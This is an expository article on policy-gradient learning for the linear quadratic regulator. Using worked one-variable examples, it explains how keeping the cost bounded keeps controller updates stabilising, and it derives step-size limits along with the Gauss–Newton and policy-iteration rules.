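# Learned controllers and the stability region: how bounds on cost keep policy updates safe

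## Feedback control, stability and cost

Feedback control steers a physical system by measuring what it does and computing the next input from the measurement. A thermostat is a simple example, and autopilots, motor drives and walking robots work the same way with more variables. Engineers have traditionally used a mathematical model of the system to design the rule that links measurement to input, then left the rule unchanged. A learning algorithm instead adjusts the rule using data, sometimes while the system is running. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) list self-driving cars and critical infrastructure among the places where learning algorithms now operate, and describe guaranteeing safety as one of the considerable challenges.

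Each update is risky because it replaces a working controller with one that has never been run. The data used for the update usually came from the old controller, so they are only indirect evidence about the new one. If the new controller makes the system unstable, deviations grow over time instead of dying out. On a real machine, they grow until a motor reaches its maximum torque, a safety switch cuts the power, or something breaks. One bad update can therefore wreck the machine even if all the others improved the controller.

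For linear systems with a quadratic cost, an algorithm can avoid destabilizing updates by keeping the cost below a fixed level. This works because the cost rises to infinity as the controller approaches instability, a property called coercivity.

### Plant, controller and closed loop

The *plant* is the physical system under control. Its *state* x is a list of n numbers that fixes, together with the inputs still to come, how the plant will move. For a pole balancing on a motorised cart, the state holds the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The *input* u is a list of m numbers that the controller may set; for the cart it is a single number, the force of the motor. A linear plant in discrete time moves by the rule

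x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t),

where the matrix A describes how the state evolves if left alone and B describes how the inputs push it. Few machines are linear, though many behave almost linearly near the point at which they normally operate.

The *controller*, or *policy*, is the rule that turns measurements into inputs. Here it measures the whole state and multiplies it by a constant *gain matrix* K, so that u = −Kx. Plant and controller together form the *closed loop*:

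x(t+1) = F x(t), with F = A − BK.

After t steps the state is therefore F^t x(0), so its long-run behaviour depends on whether the powers of F shrink. This is determined by the *spectral radius* ρ(F), the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of F. If ρ(F) is below 1, the closed loop returns to rest from every initial state, and K is *stabilising*. If ρ(F) is above 1, the state grows geometrically from some initial states. If ρ(F) is exactly 1, the state never settles from some initial states.

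The *stabilising set* contains all gains K with ρ(A − BK) < 1. *Policy Optimization in Control* (Talebi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that this set is open because eigenvalues vary continuously with the entries of a matrix. Every stabilising gain therefore has a neighbourhood that contains only stabilising gains. Continuity alone does not give the size of that neighbourhood, which a learning algorithm needs.

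The stabilising set is a set of controllers, whereas the *region of attraction* is the set of states from which a given closed loop returns to rest. The two are easy to confuse because the region of attraction of a linear loop with a stabilising gain is the whole state space. If the plant has limits or is nonlinear, the region can be smaller even when the controller is stabilising.

### The cost of a controller

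The *linear quadratic regulator* problem, or LQR, grades a gain by adding up a penalty over all future time:

J(K) = E Σ [ x(t)ᵀQ x(t) + u(t)ᵀR u(t) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The engineer chooses the symmetric matrices Q and R. Q sets how heavily the cost penalizes states away from rest, and R sets how heavily it penalizes control effort. This section assumes both are positive definite, so every nonzero state and every nonzero input adds to the cost. The expectation E is over a random initial state x(0), and the *initial-state covariance* Σ0 = E[x(0)x(0)ᵀ] describes how strongly the initial states vary in each direction.

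There is a shortcut to the infinite sum. Suppose the total cost from a start state x is xᵀPx for some matrix P. The same total must equal the cost of the present step plus the total cost from the next state, Fx. Writing this out for every x gives the *Lyapunov equation*

P = Q + KᵀRK + FᵀPF,

and averaging over start states gives J(K) = tr(P Σ0), where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*, use the same formula for a plant that random disturbances push at every step. The cost is then an average per step, and the covariance of the disturbance takes the place of Σ0.

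The formula holds only for stabilising gains. The Lyapunov equation is linear in P and often has a solution for an unstable loop too, but that solution is not the cost. A program that computes J(K) this way has to check the spectral radius separately.

For an unstable loop, the true sum is infinite if the start states cover every direction, meaning that s, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ0, is positive. The expected penalty at step t is at least q·s times the sum of the squared entries of F^t, where q is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. That sum of squares is at least ρ(F)^(2t), so if ρ(F) is 1 or more, every step adds at least q·s to the true sum.

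The proviso matters because an unstable loop can have finite cost from some start states. Take a closed loop with two separate components, one that halves at each step and one that grows by 10%. If the second component starts at zero, it stays there and the cost is finite. For a single start state and a controllable plant (one whose inputs can drive it to any state), Bu, Mesbahi and colleagues (2019) prove in *LQR through the Lens of First Order Methods* that the stabilising set is exactly the interior of the set of finite-cost gains. An arbitrarily small change to an unstable gain with finite cost can therefore make the cost infinite. In an experiment, however, a short trial from that one start state would not reveal the instability. Bu and colleagues address this by summing the cost over n linearly independent start states. A random start state with a full-rank Σ0 has the same effect.

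### The shape of the stabilising set

It would be convenient if the stabilising set were convex, meaning that it contained the straight line between any two of its members. One could then blend two controllers with good records and be sure of the result. In general it is not convex, and Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, give a compact counterexample with three state variables and three inputs. Both A and B are the identity matrix, and the two gains lead to these closed loops:

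- Under K₁, the third state variable feeds the first with a factor of 10, the first feeds the second with a factor of 1, and the second feeds nothing.
- Under K₂, the second feeds the first with a factor of 10, the first feeds the third with a factor of 1, and the third feeds nothing.

Each loop is a chain that never feeds back into itself, so any initial state reaches zero within three steps. Averaging the two gains joins the chains into a ring. The first variable now feeds each of the other two with a factor of one half, and each of them feeds the first with a factor of 5. The first variable's value therefore returns to it after two steps multiplied by 5, so the spectral radius is √5 (about 2.24).

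With Q, R and Σ0 all equal to the identity, K₁ and K₂ each have a cost of 609, but the average of the two gains has infinite cost. Hence the *cost sublevel set* at level 609, the set of all gains with cost at most 609, is not convex either. A stabilising controller guarantees that the system eventually returns to rest, but the system can still hit a mechanical stop on the way. Under K₁, for example, a unit deviation in the third variable becomes a deviation of 10 in the first before it vanishes.

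For plants with one input and two state variables, the set of stabilizing gains is convex. *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (2019) shows this in continuous time. In discrete time, stability for these plants reduces to three linear inequalities in the two entries of K, which also describe a convex set. With three state variables, the set can be non-convex. Talebi and colleagues plot such a set for a plant in which each of three variables passes its value to the next and the single input sets the last. For that plant, the gains (−0.729, 2.43, −2.7) and (0.729, 2.43, 2.7) both give a spectral radius of 0.9, but their average, (0, 2.43, 0), gives about 1.56.

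The set of stabilising gains is not convex, but it is connected when the full state is available. Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi (2019), in *On Topological and Metrical Properties of Stabilizing Feedback Gains*, show that the set is then contractible, meaning that one can shrink it continuously to a point. A path inside the set, possibly curved, therefore leads from any stabilising gain to the best one. The result depends on the freedom to choose every entry of K. If the design forces some entries to zero, as in a network where each unit reads only its neighbours, the set can split into separate pieces, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. A gradient method that moves by small steps cannot cross between pieces, so its result depends heavily on where it starts.

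### A one-variable example

Most of the theory is visible in a plant with a single state variable:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), u(t) = −k x(t), Q = R = 1.

Without control, a deviation grows by 20% per step. The closed loop multiplies the state by f = 1.2 − k at each step, so k is stabilising when f lies between −1 and 1, which means k must be between 0.2 and 2.2. If k is below 0.2, the controller pushes too weakly and the state drifts further away on one side. If k is above 2.2, the controller overcorrects and the state swings from side to side with growing amplitude.

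With start states of variance 1, the Lyapunov equation reads p = 1 + k² + f²p, which gives

J(k) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (1.2 − k)²).

| Gain k | Closed-loop factor f | Cost J(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.99 | 52.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.45 |
| 0.794 | 0.406 | 1.952 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 2.44 |
| 2.0 | −0.8 | 13.9 |
| 2.19 | −0.99 | 291 |

The cost is lowest at k ≈ 0.794, where it is about 1.952. Setting k = 1.2 brings the state to zero faster, in a single step, but the extra control effort adds more to the cost than the speed saves. As k approaches either end of the interval, the denominator goes to zero and the cost grows without limit. Outside the interval, the formula's values are meaningless. At k = 0.1, for example, it gives −4.81, but a sum of squares can't be negative, and the true cost is infinite.

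The stabilising set in this example is an interval and therefore convex, which is not true in general. The example also shows how the stabilising set differs from the region of attraction. Suppose the motor can push with a force of at most 1. At x = 5 the plant adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 per step, which the motor can only just cancel, and beyond 5 no gain will bring the state back. With k = 0.794, this limit shrinks the region of attraction from the whole line to the states between −5 and 5, even though the gain is unchanged and well inside the interval from 0.2 to 2.2.

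If A and B are known, an engineer can compute the best gain directly by solving the algebraic Riccati equation for P. Learning is for the case in which they are unknown. *Policy gradient* learning estimates the slope ∇J of the cost at the current gain K, steps downhill to K − η∇J(K), where η is the step size, and repeats from the new gain. The first gain must already stabilise the plant, because a gain that doesn't has infinite cost and so no slope to follow. Fazel and colleagues suspect that this requirement is inherent to local search, and finding a stabilising gain for an unknown plant is a separate problem.

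## Why a bounded cost keeps a controller stabilising

In the one-variable example, the cost grows without limit as k nears 0.2 or 2.2, the edges of the stability region. The cost grows this way near the edge for every linear plant if, as assumed so far, Q and R are positive definite and the start states cover every direction. A gain with cost at most c is therefore stabilising, and an engineer can compute from c how far below 1 the closed loop's spectral radius must stay.

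### Coercivity

Hu and colleagues call a cost J *coercive* on the stabilising set if J(K) goes to infinity along every sequence of stabilising gains that grows without bound or converges to a gain on the edge of the set. The edge is the set of gains with ρ(A − BK) = 1. *Policy Gradient-based Algorithms for Continuous-time Linear Quadratic Control* (2020) instead follows the convention in optimisation, where a coercive cost only has to go to infinity when the gains grow without bound, and notes that control engineers sometimes call that property "weakly coercive".

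The condition on growing gains matters because a stabilising set can be unbounded. Suppose a plant has two state variables and two inputs, A and B both equal the identity, and K is chosen so that, at each step of the closed loop, the first variable becomes a times the second and the second becomes zero. Every initial state reaches zero within two steps, so the spectral radius is 0 however large a is, while K grows with a. With Q, R and Σ0 equal to the identity, the cost is 4 + 3a², which goes to infinity as a grows.

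### Two bounds from one number

Let s, q and r be the smallest eigenvalues of Σ0, Q and R, and suppose that J(K) ≤ c.

The bound on the gain needs only the first input. At t = 0 the controller applies −Kx(0), and the expected penalty on that input is at least r times the expected squared length of Kx(0). This is in turn at least s·r·‖K‖², where ‖K‖² is the sum of the squared entries of K (the squared Frobenius norm). No other term in the cost is negative, so

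s · r · ‖K‖² ≤ c.

For the bound on the spectral radius, recall that the expected penalty at step t is at least s·q·ρ(F)^(2t). A finite cost therefore requires ρ(F) < 1, and summing the geometric series gives

c ≥ J(K) ≥ s·q·(1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + …) = s·q / (1 − ρ²),

which rearranges to

ρ(F)² ≤ 1 − s·q/c.

Bu and colleagues use the same two estimates to prove that the LQR cost is coercive. They show that the cost rises as the gain approaches the edge of the stability region, whereas here the cost is fixed and the inequality gives the stability margin.

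The Lyapunov equation leads to the same result by a different route. Let v be an eigenvector of F with length 1 and eigenvalue λ. Multiplying the equation by v on both sides (with a conjugate transpose on the left) leaves

(1 − |λ|²) · v\*Pv = v\*(Q + KᵀRK)v.

The right-hand side is at least q. On the left, v\*Pv is at most tr(P), which is at most c/s. Hence 1 − |λ|² is at least s·q/c for every eigenvalue. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (Zhu, Gao and Li, 2026) applies this eigenvector argument to a discounted cost, where it yields a weaker form of stability.

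A program that computes the cost from the Lyapunov equation needs a separate stability check, which this argument also simplifies. If |λ| were 1 or more and P were positive definite, the left-hand side would be zero or negative, but the right-hand side is positive. A positive definite solution P therefore proves stability, so the program can test P instead of computing the eigenvalues of F. In the one-variable example, the value −4.81 at k = 0.1 fails this test.

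The bound on the spectral radius is exact for a one-variable plant that is stable by itself and runs with k = 0, so it can't be tightened without more information. With several variables, it can be very loose. The two-variable loop above has a cost of 304 at a = 10, for which the bound allows a spectral radius of up to 0.998, but the true value is 0. A high cost is therefore poor evidence that a loop is close to instability. Multiplying Q and R by ten doesn't change the bound, because it multiplies both q and c by ten. A state direction with a very small penalty weakens the bound, because it makes q small relative to c.

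### The one-variable example at different cost levels

In the one-variable example, the constants s, q and r all equal 1. The condition J(k) ≤ 5 reads

1 + k² ≤ 5 · (1 − (1.2 − k)²), or 6k² − 12k + 3.2 ≤ 0,

so k lies between about 0.317 and 1.683. The closed-loop factor f = 1.2 − k then runs from 0.883 down to −0.483 and is at most 0.883 in size. The general bound gives √(1 − 1/5) ≈ 0.894, which is only slightly weaker. The gain bound gives |k| ≤ √5 ≈ 2.24 and adds nothing here, because the stabilising interval already ends at 2.2.

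For any level c above the minimum of about 1.952, the same algebra puts the ends of the interval at

k = (1.2c ± √(c² − 1.44c − 1)) / (c + 1).

| Cost level c | Gains with J(k) ≤ c | Largest closed-loop factor (size) | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.490 to 1.224 | 0.710 | 0.775 |
| 5 | 0.317 to 1.683 | 0.883 | 0.894 |
| 10 | 0.255 to 1.927 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| 100 | 0.205 to 2.171 | 0.9948 | 0.9950 |

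As the cost bound c grows, the interval of allowed gains widens towards the stabilising interval from 0.2 to 2.2, but it doesn't reach either end for any finite c. At large c, the lowest allowed gain is about 0.52/c above 0.2 and the highest is about 2.9/c below 2.2. The gap is wider at the top because control effort adds more to the cost at large gains.

A higher cost bound c admits more controllers, so learning can start from a poor one, but some of them are barely stable. The slowest loop allowed halves a deviation in about 6 steps at c = 5 and about 130 steps at c = 100. Both controllers are stabilising, but on a real machine the slower one might appear to do nothing.

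### Why the sublevel set is compact

The cost sublevel set at level c is compact, meaning that it is bounded and contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its gains. It is bounded because of the gain bound. To show that it contains the limits, take a sequence of gains in the set that converges to some K. Every gain in the sequence satisfies ρ² ≤ 1 − s·q/c, and the spectral radius ρ is continuous, so K satisfies the same inequality and is stabilising. The cost J is also continuous at K, because solving the Lyapunov equation gives J as a ratio of polynomials in the entries of K whose denominator is nonzero there. The denominator is zero only if the product of two eigenvalues of F, or the square of one, equals 1, which can't happen when every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1. So J(K) ≤ c, and K belongs to the set.

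Continuity alone is not enough because, as Bu and colleagues point out, it only shows that the sublevel set contains those limits that are themselves stabilising. Coercivity rules out a sequence of gains in the sublevel set that approaches the boundary of the stability region.

Since the sublevel set is compact and the stabilising set is open, a positive distance separates the sublevel set from the edge of the stabilising set. At c = 5 in the example, this distance is 0.117 at the lower end and 0.517 at the upper end. Compactness also guarantees that a best gain exists, provided that some gain stabilises the plant. Every quantity that varies continuously with K, including the curvature of the cost, has an upper bound over the sublevel set. Cen and Chi (2023) note in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* that no such bound holds over the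 whole stabilising set, because the cost becomes infinite at its edge.

### The general theorem and its assumptions

Hu and colleagues state the result for any cost J that is coercive and twice continuously differentiable on a set of feasible controllers. Neither the set nor the cost needs to be convex. They prove that every sublevel set is compact and that the gradient of J has a finite smoothness constant L on it. They also prove that gradient descent from a feasible start stays feasible if its fixed step size is below 2/L, a condition that the next section derives.

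For LQR, the two assumptions on J follow from assumptions about the control problem, each of which does a specific job:

- Q is positive definite, so a state that fails to die out keeps adding to the cost.
- R is positive definite, so large gains are expensive.
- Σ0 is positive definite, so the start states excite every unstable direction (a later section shows what happens otherwise).
- The plant is linear and does not change, the controller measures the whole state, and the cost runs over all future time without a discount.

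*A Lifted Hessian-Riemannian Gradient Flow for LQR Synthesis under Passivity Constraints* (2026) relaxes the condition on Q in a continuous-time version. Q may ignore some states as long as the plant is *detectable*, meaning that any motion that does not die out by itself shows up in the states that Q does penalise. The cost is still infinite for every non-stabilising gain, and sublevel sets are still compact. However, q is then 0, so the bound 1 − s·q/c equals 1 and gives no explicit margin. Some condition on Q is still necessary, because with Q = 0 a controller that does nothing has zero cost even on an unstable plant.

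Continuous time also changes the gain bound. *Revisiting Strong Duality, Hidden Convexity, and Gradient Dominance* (2025) derives

c ≥ s · r · ‖K‖² / (2‖A‖ + 2‖B‖·‖K‖),

so for large gains the guaranteed cost grows in proportion to ‖K‖ rather than its square. The reason is that a strong gain can bring the state down sooner, so the large inputs last for less time. In discrete time, the first input always lasts a full step.

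Adding up the costs of several plants under one controller preserves coercivity. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) argues that a sequence of controllers approaching the edge of the common stabilising set also approaches the edge of at least one plant's stabilising set, and that plant's cost drives the sum to infinity. Shakeri, Baranyi and Mesbahi (2026), in *Hidden Star-Convexity in Policy Optimization for Gain-Scheduled LQR*, show the same for a schedule that blends several gains as operating conditions vary. They also construct a family of two plants for which the summed cost has a local minimum that is not global. A descent method could stop there with a mediocre controller, because coercivity does not guarantee convergence to the best gain, but that controller would still stabilise both plants.

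### The cost as a barrier

Optimisation algorithms usually enforce a constraint by *projection*: after each update, they replace a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. This works well for convex sets with a simple description. The set of stabilising gains is generally not convex, and it depends on A and B, which the learner doesn't know. Hu (2023), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control, Part II*, explains that gradient descent doesn't need projection here because the cost itself acts as a barrier. Interior-point methods add a term that grows to infinity at the edge of the allowed set. The LQR cost already does this at the edge of the stabilising set, so an algorithm that keeps lowering the cost also keeps the gain stabilising.

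With an accurate model, a simpler safeguard is to compute the eigenvalues of A − BK before using K and reject the gain if any of them has magnitude 1 or more. With an inaccurate model, this check can accept a gain that destabilises the plant. Suppose an engineer believes that the one-variable plant multiplies the state by 1.1 when the true factor is 1.2. The gain k = 0.15 then seems safe, with a predicted closed-loop factor of 0.95, but the true closed-loop factor is 1.05, so deviations grow.

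The cost, by contrast, can come from trials on the plant itself. Starting from x = 1 with k = 0.15, the running total of penalties passes 5 at the fifth step. The engineer can stop the trial there, because later penalties can't be negative and so this gain must be outside the sublevel set at c = 5. A total below 5 after five steps would not prove that the gain is inside the set, because the bound applies to the infinite sum.

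An update has a finite length, so it can jump over this barrier, from a stabilising gain to an unstable one, without visiting the high-cost gains in between. Measuring the new gain's cost would reveal the mistake, but that requires running the unstable controller. A safe algorithm therefore has to limit the update before running the new gain, so that the cost stays below c.

### Stability without good behaviour

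A cost bound gives a loose limit on how large the state can become. The total cost from a start state x(0) is at most (c/s)·‖x(0)‖², and each step adds at least q·‖x(t)‖², so the state can never exceed √(c/(s·q)) times its initial size. For the gain K₁ from the previous section, which has a cost of 609, this factor is about 25, while the true worst case is 10. Because the limit scales with the start state, it can't guarantee that a position or temperature stays below a fixed value.

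The bound also does not keep inputs within what a motor can deliver. For example, k = 1.683 is inside the sublevel set at c = 5, but a start state of 1 then requires a force of 1.683, and the motor in the earlier example could supply only 1.

Good transient behaviour would need a stronger condition, such as a matrix norm of F below 1, which makes every state shrink at every step. Cen and Chi define their feasible set by this norm, so their set would exclude K₁ even though K₁ is stabilising.

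The margin also applies only to the plant as modelled. If the measurement in the one-variable example arrives one step late, so that u(t) = −k x(t−1), the loop is stable only for k between 0.2 and 1, and the upper half of the sublevel interval at c = 5 is unstable. The gain k = 1.2, which brings the state to zero in one step without the delay, produces oscillations that grow by about 10% per step with it. A cost measured in trials on the delayed plant rises to infinity as k approaches 1, which puts the barrier at the true stability limit. A model without the delay misplaces the barrier, because the cost it gives is still finite at k = 1.

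Engineers usually add a separate requirement so that a controller can tolerate dynamics missing from the model. Hu and colleagues describe an H∞ constraint, which caps the closed loop's worst-case amplification of disturbances. A controller that meets it remains stable under any unmodelled effect whose amplification is small enough, including nonlinear or time-varying ones. The constraint shrinks the set of allowed controllers, and the usual cost for this problem can stay finite at the edge of this smaller set. Keeping the cost bounded therefore no longer guarantees that the controller stays inside it.

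## How far an exact policy update may move

An algorithm has to limit the length of each update to keep it from jumping over the cost barrier. The limit is easiest to derive when the algorithm can compute the gradient ∇J exactly, for instance from known A and B. If the algorithm estimates the gradient, the limit must include an extra margin for the estimation error.

### One gradient, six step sizes

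Take the one-variable plant and start at the lower end of the sublevel set at c = 5, where k is about 0.317. The slope of the cost is

J′(k) = (2k − 2f·J(k)) / (1 − f²), with f = 1.2 − k,

which is about −37.2 at this gain. The cost falls steeply as k increases, so every gradient update raises k. The step size η decides by how much.

| Step size η | New gain k | Closed-loop factor f | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|
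| 0.003 | 0.429 | 0.771 | 2.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.689 | 0.511 | 2.00 |
| 0.03 | 1.434 | −0.234 | 3.23 |
| 0.04 | 1.807 | −0.607 | 6.75 |
| 0.05 | 2.179 | −0.979 | 140 |
| 0.06 | 2.552 | −1.352 | infinite |

A step of about 0.0128 would reach the best gain. Steps up to 0.0367 keep the cost at or below 5, and steps up to about 0.0506 keep the loop stable. The cost is so steep near the edge that rounding the start to exactly 0.317 changes the 140 in the table to about 117.

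The step of 0.05 produces a stabilising controller, but a second step of the same size would make the system unstable. At k = 2.179 the slope is about 6,790, so the second step would put the gain near −337, and the closed loop would multiply the state by more than 300 at every time step. A safe rule must therefore keep the cost from rising, which is stricter than keeping the next controller stable.

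### Smoothness on a sublevel set

In optimisation, a cost is *smooth* with constant L if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Such a cost lies below a quadratic bowl drawn at any point, and an algorithm can use the bowl to work out how far it can go before the cost might rise again. The LQR cost has no such constant over the whole stabilising set because, as Fazel and colleagues point out, no quadratic bowl can stay above a cost that becomes infinite at the boundary.

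A cost sublevel set is compact, so the curvature of the cost has a finite maximum, L, over the set. In the one-variable example, the curvature is greatest at the lower end of the set. L is about 44 at c = 2.5, 652 at c = 5, 6,340 at c = 10 and 7.3 million at c = 100, so at high cost levels it grows roughly as the cube of c. A poor starting controller has a high cost, so the L that covers it is very large and the guaranteed step is very small.

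If the whole straight segment from K to K′ lies in the sublevel set, then

J(K′) ≤ J(K) + ⟨∇J(K), K′ − K⟩ + (L/2)·‖K′ − K‖²,

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. This is the *descent inequality*. Putting in the gradient update K′ = K − η∇J(K) gives

J(K′) ≤ J(K) − η(1 − Lη/2)·‖∇J(K)‖².

The bracket is positive for any step size η below 2/L, so the cost falls unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/L. In the example, the guaranteed fall at that step size is 1.06, and the actual fall is 1.41.

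### Why the segment has to stay in the set

The whole segment must lie in the sublevel set, not just its two ends, because the set need not be convex, as the gains K₁ and K₂ from the three-variable example show. For an update, nobody yet knows whether even the far end lies in the set.

The descent inequality holds with this L only if the segment between the current gain and the new one stays in the sublevel set, which already implies that the new gain is stabilising. It would therefore be circular to use the inequality to show that the new gain has a lower cost, and then conclude that the new gain is stabilising. If the new gain is outside the stability region, the inequality is false for every finite L, since its left side is infinite.

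Hu and colleagues break the circle by covering the update in short pieces. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Choose a step size slightly below 2/L and write it as 2/(L + ω), with ω positive. Because the curvature varies continuously, a slightly larger sublevel set exists on which it is at most L + ω.
2. Since the original set is compact, a positive distance δ separates it from everything outside the larger set. A move shorter than δ from any gain in the original set therefore ends in the larger set. This needs no knowledge of the cost along the way.
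3. Go a distance of at most 0.9δ along the update. The inequality now applies legitimately, with L + ω in place of L, and shows that the cost has not risen at any point of this piece. The piece therefore lies in the original set.
4. Repeat from the end of the piece, still in the direction of the original gradient. All pieces have the same length, so a finite number of them covers the update.

The new gain therefore has a cost no higher than the old one's, so it lies in the same sublevel set. The same L applies to the next update and, by induction, to all later ones.

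In the example at c = 5, let the larger set be the one at cost 5.5. It extends 0.012 further at the lower end and 0.043 further at the upper end, so δ is 0.012. The curvature on the larger set reaches about 903, which allows a step size of 2/903, or 0.0022. An update with that step size moves k by 0.082, and eight pieces cover it. A thinner margin and more pieces allow step sizes closer to 2/652. The algorithm makes the whole update at once, because the pieces exist only in the proof.

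Hu and colleagues also show that the gradient tends to zero and that the smallest squared gradient among the first n + 1 controllers is at most J(K₀)/(C(n + 1)), where C = η − Lη²/2.

Keeping the step below 2/L is sufficient but, for this plant, far from necessary. At c = 5 the limit is about 0.0031, yet a fixed step of 0.01 works well because the first update moves to a region where the curvature is around 10, and 0.01 is a short step there. L reflects the curvature at the worst gain in the set, which here is the starting gain. The limit cannot be raised in general, though, because on a quadratic cost with curvature L everywhere, any longer step overshoots and raises the cost.

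### A safe distance in every direction

Fazel and colleagues put a size on the neighbourhood of stabilising gains that surrounds each stabilising K. With s and q the smallest eigenvalues of Σ0 and Q, as before, every gain K′ with

‖K′ − K‖ ≤ s·q / (4·J(K)·‖B‖·(‖A − BK‖ + 1))

is stabilising, whatever rule produced it. The norms here are spectral norms, which measure the most a matrix can stretch a vector.

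The proof uses Σ_K, the covariance of the state summed over all time steps. Σ_K grows without bound as the spectral radius approaches 1, but within the stated distance of K it can change by at most J(K)/q. A path from K to an unstable gain would have to pass through gains with arbitrarily large Σ_K, so no such path can stay within that distance.

For k = 0.317, the formula gives a distance of 0.027, while the true distance to the edge is 0.117. The formula's distance shrinks as the cost rises, and an algorithm can compute it from the current cost and bounds on the sizes of two matrices.

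Fazel and colleagues also derive an explicit step size for gradient descent from these quantities. At the same starting gain, it is about 0.000036, roughly a thousandth of the longest step that does not raise the cost. The formula is valuable as a proof that some computable step works, but the step is too small to be practical.

### From safe updates to the best controller

Convergence to the best controller needs a further property, *gradient dominance*, which Hu and colleagues state for LQR as

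J(K) − J(K\*) ≤ ‖∇J(K)‖² / (2μ), with μ = 2s²r / ‖Σ_K\*‖,

where K\* is the best gain and r is the smallest eigenvalue of R. A small gradient therefore means a cost close to the best. In the example μ is about 1.67, so a slope of 0.1 puts the cost within 0.003 of the minimum.

To see where this comes from, write the gradient as ∇J(K) = 2EΣ_K, with

E = HK − BᵀPA and H = R + BᵀPB.

The matrix E measures how much the cost could be reduced by changing only the present input and then returning to the gain K. At a state x, such a change reduces the cost by at most xᵀEᵀH⁻¹Ex. The cost gap between K and the best controller is the sum of the reductions from replacing K's input with the best controller's at each step of the best controller's trajectory, so the gap is small whenever E is small. If the start states cover every direction, a small gradient implies a small E, because Σ_K is at least Σ0.

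So every gain with zero gradient is optimal, and LQR has only one optimal gain. Each sublevel set is therefore connected, because a separate piece would have its own minimum of the cost, and that would be a second gain with zero gradient.

Gradient dominance together with the descent inequality gives a rate. For a step size η of at most 1/L,

J(K_n) − J(K\*) ≤ (1 − μη)ⁿ · (J(K₀) − J(K\*)).

Optimisers call this *linear convergence*: each update removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. Starting from k = 0.317 with η = 1/L, the bound guarantees a reduction of only 0.26% per update, or about 2,230 updates to come within 0.01 of the best cost. In practice it takes about 130, and a step size of 0.01 takes only ten. The curvature near the best gain is only 7.1, so a step size chosen for the start is smaller than necessary for most of the run.

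*Power-Constrained Policy Gradient Methods for LQR* (Verma, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes smoothness and gradient dominance as properties that LQR has only locally. In discrete time, smoothness requires a bound on the cost, while gradient dominance holds with the constant μ above for every stabilising gain.

In continuous time gradient dominance is weaker too. Consider the plant whose state changes at the rate 0.2x + u, with u = −kx and unit penalties. Its cost is

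J(k) = (1 + k²) / (2(k − 0.2)) for k above 0.2.

As k rises from 100 to 1,000, the cost grows from about 50 to about 500, but the slope stays at about 0.5. The gap grows tenfold while the gradient barely changes, so no single μ covers all stabilising gains. Each sublevel set still has its own μ, but that μ shrinks as the cost level rises. Starting from a very large gain, gradient descent with a fixed step size first lowers the cost by a roughly constant amount per update. It removes a constant fraction of the gap only once the gain is moderate. This does not affect safety, because the descent argument does not use μ.

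### Three exact update rules

Plain gradient descent treats all entries of K alike. Fazel and colleagues compare it with two rules that rescale the gradient. The *natural gradient* divides out Σ_K, so directions in which the state is large don't dominate the update. *Gauss–Newton* also divides out H, which measures how strongly a change in input affects the cost.

| Rule | Update | Steps that lower the cost | Information needed |
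|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | K − η∇J(K) | below 2/L | ∇J |
| Natural gradient | K − η∇J(K)Σ_K⁻¹ | below 1/‖H‖ | ∇J and Σ_K |
| Gauss–Newton | K − ηH⁻¹∇J(K)Σ_K⁻¹ | below 1 | ∇J, Σ_K and H |

The limits for the last two rules don't contain L. They come from an exact formula for the difference in cost between two stabilising gains. For the Gauss–Newton update, the formula of Fazel and colleagues reduces to

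J(K′) − J(K) = −4η(1 − η) · tr(Σ_K′ EᵀH⁻¹E).

The trace is never negative, so the cost cannot rise for any η between 0 and 1, regardless of the cost's curvature. The formula doesn't simplify this way for gradient descent, because the update contains the old covariance Σ_K while the formula contains the new one. A proof therefore has to bound the difference between them.

The formula is valid only if K′ is stabilising, so using it to prove that K′ is stabilising would again be circular. We can avoid this by increasing η gradually from zero. As long as the gain is stabilising, the formula keeps its cost at or below J(K), and coercivity then keeps the gain away from the edge of the stability region. Fazel and colleagues thank Bin Hu for pointing out a missing step in their proof. It was probably this one, since the appendix now proves separately that the new gain is stabilising.

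The step sizes that their theorem gives for Gauss–Newton and the natural gradient need halving, because the proof drops the factor 2 from the gradient 2EΣ_K. The Gauss–Newton step goes from η = 1 to η = ½, the value that Hu and colleagues use, and the natural gradient step becomes 1/(2‖H‖) or less. With the true gradient, η = 1 makes the right-hand side of the cost formula zero. In the example, this step moves k from 0.317 to 1.683, the opposite end of the same sublevel set, where the cost is again exactly 5.

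At η = ½, the Gauss–Newton update becomes

K′ = H⁻¹BᵀPA,

which is *policy iteration*, a standard method of reinforcement learning that control engineers know as Kleinman's algorithm. It computes the cost matrix P of the present controller, then picks the gain that would be best for one step if the present controller took over afterwards. From k = 0.317 it goes to 1.000, 0.811 and 0.7937, with costs of 2.083, 1.953 and 1.952. The last gain is within 0.0002 of the best one. Hu and colleagues report that convergence is faster than linear near the optimum, and the example shows it.

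In the example, policy iteration needs two updates to come within 0.01 of the best cost, while the theorem guarantees at most seven. The natural gradient with η = 1/12 needs four updates, while the guarantee is at most 42.

The better rules require more information. An algorithm can estimate Σ_K from the states it records during trials, but H depends on B and P. Fazel and colleagues left a sample-based version of Gauss–Newton as an open problem. Hu and colleagues note that least-squares methods can perform policy iteration without a model of the plant. With an exact model, policy iteration is the obvious choice among the three, and the limits on gradient descent matter mainly where only ∇J is available.

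### Letting a line search choose the step

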